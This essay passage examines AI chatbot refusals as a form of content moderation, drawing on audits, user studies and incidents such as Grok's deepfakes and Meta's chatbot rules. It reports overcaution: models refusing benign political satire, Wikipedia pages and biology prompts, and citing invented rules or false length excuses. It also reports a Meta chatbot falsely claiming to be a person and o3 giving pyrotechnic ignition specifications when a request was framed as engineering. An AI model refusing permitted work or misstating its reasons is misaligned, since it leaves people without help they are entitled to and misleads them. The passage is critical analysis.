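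Indonesia and Malaysia were the first of several countries to ban Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it published *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). The European Union went further and banned "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated CSAM, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to a European Commission announcement that month. Where it applies, a company that refuses such requests is obeying the law, so anyone who objects has to take it up with legislators.

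Grok was not a controlled test, because the feature was new and the publicity probably attracted more users to it. Keeping edited photographs out of public replies, the kind of design measure Ravi Iyer favours, would also have helped. But a user could still have saved a picture and sent it round a school, which the service can prevent only by refusing to make the picture.

### Meta's written rules

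Meta's own rules allowed harmful chatbot answers. In August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal document that told staff and contractors which answers were acceptable. *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) covers his findings. The document allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, false medical information, and help for a user arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. When Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passage on romance with children and said the passage had been a mistake.

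This counts against Willner's view that moderation fails mostly in sorting content, because a classifier that followed Meta's document perfectly would have allowed those conversations. Few companies have moderated more content than Meta, and it still made this error. The document shows what Meta permitted, but not how many children had such conversations.

Horwitz also told the story of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired cook with a cognitive impairment. A Meta chatbot flirted with him, told him it was real and gave him an address in New York, and he suffered a fatal fall on his way there. Horwitz himself argued that a company that offers something to 3 billion people should expect a few tragedies. But Wongbandue hadn't asked for anything that a chatbot ought to refuse, and he needed it to tell him that it wasn't a person.

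### Missing context, other models and missing numbers

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general reason for doubting refusals. A model often doesn't have the information that makes a request harmful. The text of a phishing email can look like ordinary marketing, and the fraud may lie in a linked page that the model isn't given. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email filters.

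In records of fraud, abusive requests can look legitimate. Cambodian scammers who posed as lawyers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, and a chatbot that refused to translate lawyers' letters would also turn away real lawyers. Intent can be even harder to judge in biology. In May 2026, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would give the chikungunya virus new properties. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon.

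But a company has access to more than the single exchange its model responds to. The romance scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, and a few users in the network identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice. An investigator who reads the whole account will often find the missing context. This requires staff to read private conversations, which many critics of paternalism would like even less than a refusal. The objection is also much weaker for a request to undress a photograph of a classmate, where the picture and the instruction usually provide enough context.

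People can also download some models and run them on their own machines, beyond the reach of any company's filters or bans. The campaign against Japan's prime minister suggests that well-funded groups already have alternatives. Yet the Chinese operators who wrote about data centres used ChatGPT, even though China's strategy for covert operations emphasised locally run Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't tell why they did. Convenience evidently still matters, so a refusal may slow down some people who could go elsewhere.

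These records can't show how many people refusals slow down. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as notable and novel, not typical. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no case to investigate, which probably makes refusals look less effective than they are. No company has published a comparison with a similar service that refuses nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic also gain from looking vigilant, and in its September report Anthropic accuses several of its Chinese competitors of copying its models.

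Adler proposed regular public reporting as a partial remedy. In 2021 his team discovered that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to produce sexual stories, some involving children, and that the AI had sometimes started them. OpenAI then banned erotica. By his account, the staff did not want to be "morality police" but lacked the tools to manage such use safely. When Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults because it had mitigated the mental health risks, Adler asked for proof. He wanted the company to publish reports on those risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with other safety data. OpenAI had just released figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among its users, but without earlier figures to show whether things were improving.

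Adler was writing about mental health, but the same approach would work for refusals. A company could publish how many requests its models and filters turn away, why, and how many in a random sample prove harmless when a person reads them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main transparency pages give none of these numbers.

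## What audits and user studies show about refusals as moderation

Critics of social networks usually ask whether moderation is accurate, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether users are told the reason for a decision and can appeal it. If refusing is a form of moderating, chatbots should meet the same standards. So far they do badly at giving reasons and allowing appeals, and their accuracy and consistency vary widely between models.

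### Consistency between countries and over time

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven kinds of political request, publishing the results in July. The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the time for the first group and 14% for the second. The queries came from Australia, where people may legally write such flyers and limericks.

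Refusal rates varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of these requests for the permissive group and 59% for the restrictive one, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused almost the same share for both groups, 23% and 24%. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, but Grok 4 Fast also wrote satire depicting or endorsing violence against the authorities more often than any other model, 35% of the time.

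Some refusals cited local speech laws, so the models may have learned those laws. That would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which has no such law in force, but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The Board could not determine the cause. It used few prompts, all in English, and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so people using the ordinary apps may get different results.

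Meta finances the trust that pays for the Board, and one of the ten models was Meta's. The Board used CoPE, the model that Willner's company sells, to separate answers from refusals. CoPE's labels matched human reviewers' 97% of the time. None of the ten models is now its maker's leading model. At least two, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were still available to developers in August 2026, when Jordan (2026) tested them for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*.

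In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat refusals as content moderation. Every two weeks from the summer of 2025, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded, to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, with DeepSeek in between. People rarely ask chatbots to repeat Wikipedia pages, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but using the same texts each time makes changes easier to spot.

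Some refusal patterns changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion that it had previously repeated. Texas legislators were then debating a bill on abortion medication, but the researchers had no evidence of a connection. They had collected about ten pages per topic, so the rise on Israel may amount to only four pages.

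Refusals also depend partly on chance. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements, but when the researchers asked it 100 times, it refused 75 times. An auditor who asks only once may therefore mistake random variation for a new policy. A user may have a request refused in the morning and answered in the afternoon, which a moderation team would count as a fault even if nobody had changed the rules.

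### The reasons that models give

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising President Erdoğan of Turkey, but wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. In one refusal, it cited a rule against such material that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such rules existed. A chatbot may therefore invent the rule it cites, which is a different error from a social network citing the wrong existing rule in a removal notice.

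About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. GPT-4.1 described a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long to repeat, yet Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 instances in which it had repeated something longer. Excluding refusals that cited length, both models refused between 1.1% and 1.2% of the pages. This complicates one of the study's main findings, that GPT-5's lower refusal rate confirms OpenAI's account of reducing refusals. If length was the real reason, refusals on policy grounds hardly changed; otherwise, most of GPT-4.1's refusals misled users about the reason.

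Models also have a limited ability to predict their own refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) measured how well four models could predict whether they would refuse a request. On a scale where zero means guessing, GPT-5.2, which the Board also tested, scored 1.78 on clearly safe requests but only 0.51 on those that leaned safe. A model that can't predict its refusals probably shouldn't be trusted to explain them, although the two tasks are different.

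*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that newer models varied the wording of their refusals and gave reasons, whereas 72% of the 144 unexplained refusals from the older GPT-4o had identical wording. The added explanations are an improvement only if the reasons are true. The Board wants companies to give users a specific notice when a law, government pressure or an explicit company policy has affected an answer. Meta already tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request. An AI company could give such a notice fairly easily when a filter causes the refusal, because a classifier normally records which category it flagged. There may be no such record when the model itself refuses.

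### Policies and appeals

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, compared the policies of 14 tools for making text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. The policies were collected in September and December 2024, and some have changed since. Like social networks' policies, they covered forbidden content, detection and penalties. They rarely justified the rules beyond general statements about safety, and they gave few details of how detection worked. Only five clearly described a way to appeal other than legal action, and most appeals concerned restricted accounts, not blocked requests. DreamStudio, an image generator, suggested that users unhappy with a blurred picture try another prompt.

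DreamStudio's advice has some merit, because a user can rephrase a request in seconds, while an appeal that takes three days doesn't help someone who wants a bedtime story tonight. Staff also couldn't review every refusal on a service where a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would turn away 12 million harmless requests a week. But all 14 tools forbade users to bypass their restrictions, so a person who keeps rewording an innocent prompt may look like someone attempting a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. The case for allowing appeals is much stronger when refusals count towards a ban. One user reported on Reddit that it took five months to recover an account after DALL-E's filters led to a ban.

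That complaint comes from the second half of the study, in which Gao and colleagues read 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments, all from October 2024 or earlier, about creative work with six of the tools. Some users were grateful for the filters, and one was glad that OpenAI's filters protected teenagers from fake pornography. Others described moderation that was hard to take seriously. DALL-E blocked the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait. It refused to draw Batman marrying Catwoman but drew the wedding of two other comic-book heroes. Gemini wouldn't write a script for a relaxation video with finger snapping, on the grounds that it could be dangerous and needed a professional.

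People with a grievance are more likely to post, so the study can't show how common such errors were. Its evidence that filters blocked malicious requests has the same weakness, because it comes from users' own examples and omits requests that got through unnoticed.

### What users prefer

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, is a website that shows visitors two models' answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, made before 2025 with models older than any the Board tested. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Technical refusals, such as a model saying it has no access to live prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

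Users were a little more accepting of refusals when the request was plainly sensitive. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. They won 15% of the time for prompts about illegal activity.

The votes don't show that the other refusals were mistakes, because the person voting is the person who made the request. If someone asks for a phishing email and only one model writes it, that model will probably get the vote, and the people who would have received the email have no say. The votes measure the downside of a refusal for the user, which companies ought to know, but not the harm it spares other people.

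Pasch also reports better evidence of over-refusal. OpenAI's filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. But the filter makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues found that it flagged a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to estimate a discrete choice model, which infers from people's choices how much they value different features of a product. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky prompts. Uniform moderation rules could therefore strengthen the proprietary firms. For now, users whom one company turns away, including fraudsters, can try another.

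### Whether companies can reduce the errors

Willner's view of bad refusals as classification errors implies that companies can measure them and bring them down. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, offer some support. They tested 21 models that anyone can download, most of them older and much smaller than the leading chatbots, and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. These are three of their results on OR-Bench, a test that includes harmless prompts that look dangerous:

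| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen refused fewer harmless requests than Llama and also complied with fewer harmful ones, so a company can cut false positives without necessarily helping more people do harm. The errors were also unevenly distributed. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Apparently, mentioning a religious group was enough to trigger a refusal, a mistake that social networks' filters have long made too.

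In August 2026 Jordan ran the hard version of OR-Bench on Claude Opus 5, a recent model though no longer Anthropic's newest. A filtering classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals, which fits Forum AI's complaint that filters are a crude way to make these decisions. Ordinary users will meet far fewer refusals, because the test consists of difficult cases.

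*RefusalBench* (May 2026) reports much worse results in biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign research prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. These percentages are rough, because there were only 12 such prompts, each repeated five times. Still, Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1% of all the prompts, including the less benign ones. Anthropic may have decided to accept turning away many honest biologists in order to stop one who wants to make a weapon. If so, these refusals come partly from a value judgment, which the company has to defend as well as improve its classifier.

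Another of Jordan's results bears on the charge of "epistemic paternalism". He took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused in 263 cases. Models that behave this way withhold the means to do something but still explain the subject. The models refused more often when asked to pass judgment. When he asked Opus 5 which institution of a certain kind best deserved some criticism, it complied only 29% of the time, though he had chosen questions it had already refused at least once.

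### Partial answers in place of refusals

Practitioners also reply that a chatbot can often give a warning or a partial answer where it would once have refused. Users seem to prefer this. In Pasch's data, answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for refusals. But a warning attached to a full answer does nothing to stop someone who means harm, so partial answers matter more for dangerous requests.

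OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the company's earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then to comply or refuse. One of them, o3, gave full electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

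Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead. One program scores its helpfulness, *h*, and another its compliance with the safety policy, *s*, each from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is *h* × *s*. Suppose complete bomb instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general account without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the policy allows. OpenAI changed the policy to match, and its test is now whether an answer would meaningfully help someone do harm. The model should still refuse if a user explicitly states a harmful intention.

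The team compared o3 with GPT-5, and compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They report that the new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer, kept safety about the same for openly malicious ones, made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. OpenAI has since replaced both o3 and GPT-5 with newer models. The test defined safety by OpenAI's own policy, so it can't show whether that policy restricts the right things. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 withheld the figures even from the user who wrote like an engineer and suggested consulting the manufacturer and a licensed professional, so an honest fireworks technician would have got more from o3.

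Dai and colleagues object that partial answers can become silent refusals, which leave users unaware that anything is missing. In their worst example, DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead gave a different text that called the island an inalienable part of China. GPT-5 also offered them summaries and redacted versions in place of the pages they had asked for. Their refusal rates count only responses in which the model openly declined, so a fall in the number of refusals may partly reflect a change in how models refuse.

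The objection is serious, but a company can address it without returning to flat refusals. GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics question stated which figures were withheld and why. If the writer who asked about a decades-old bombing got the same kind of explanation, she would know that the missing quantities had been left out deliberately and could look for them in a court record.
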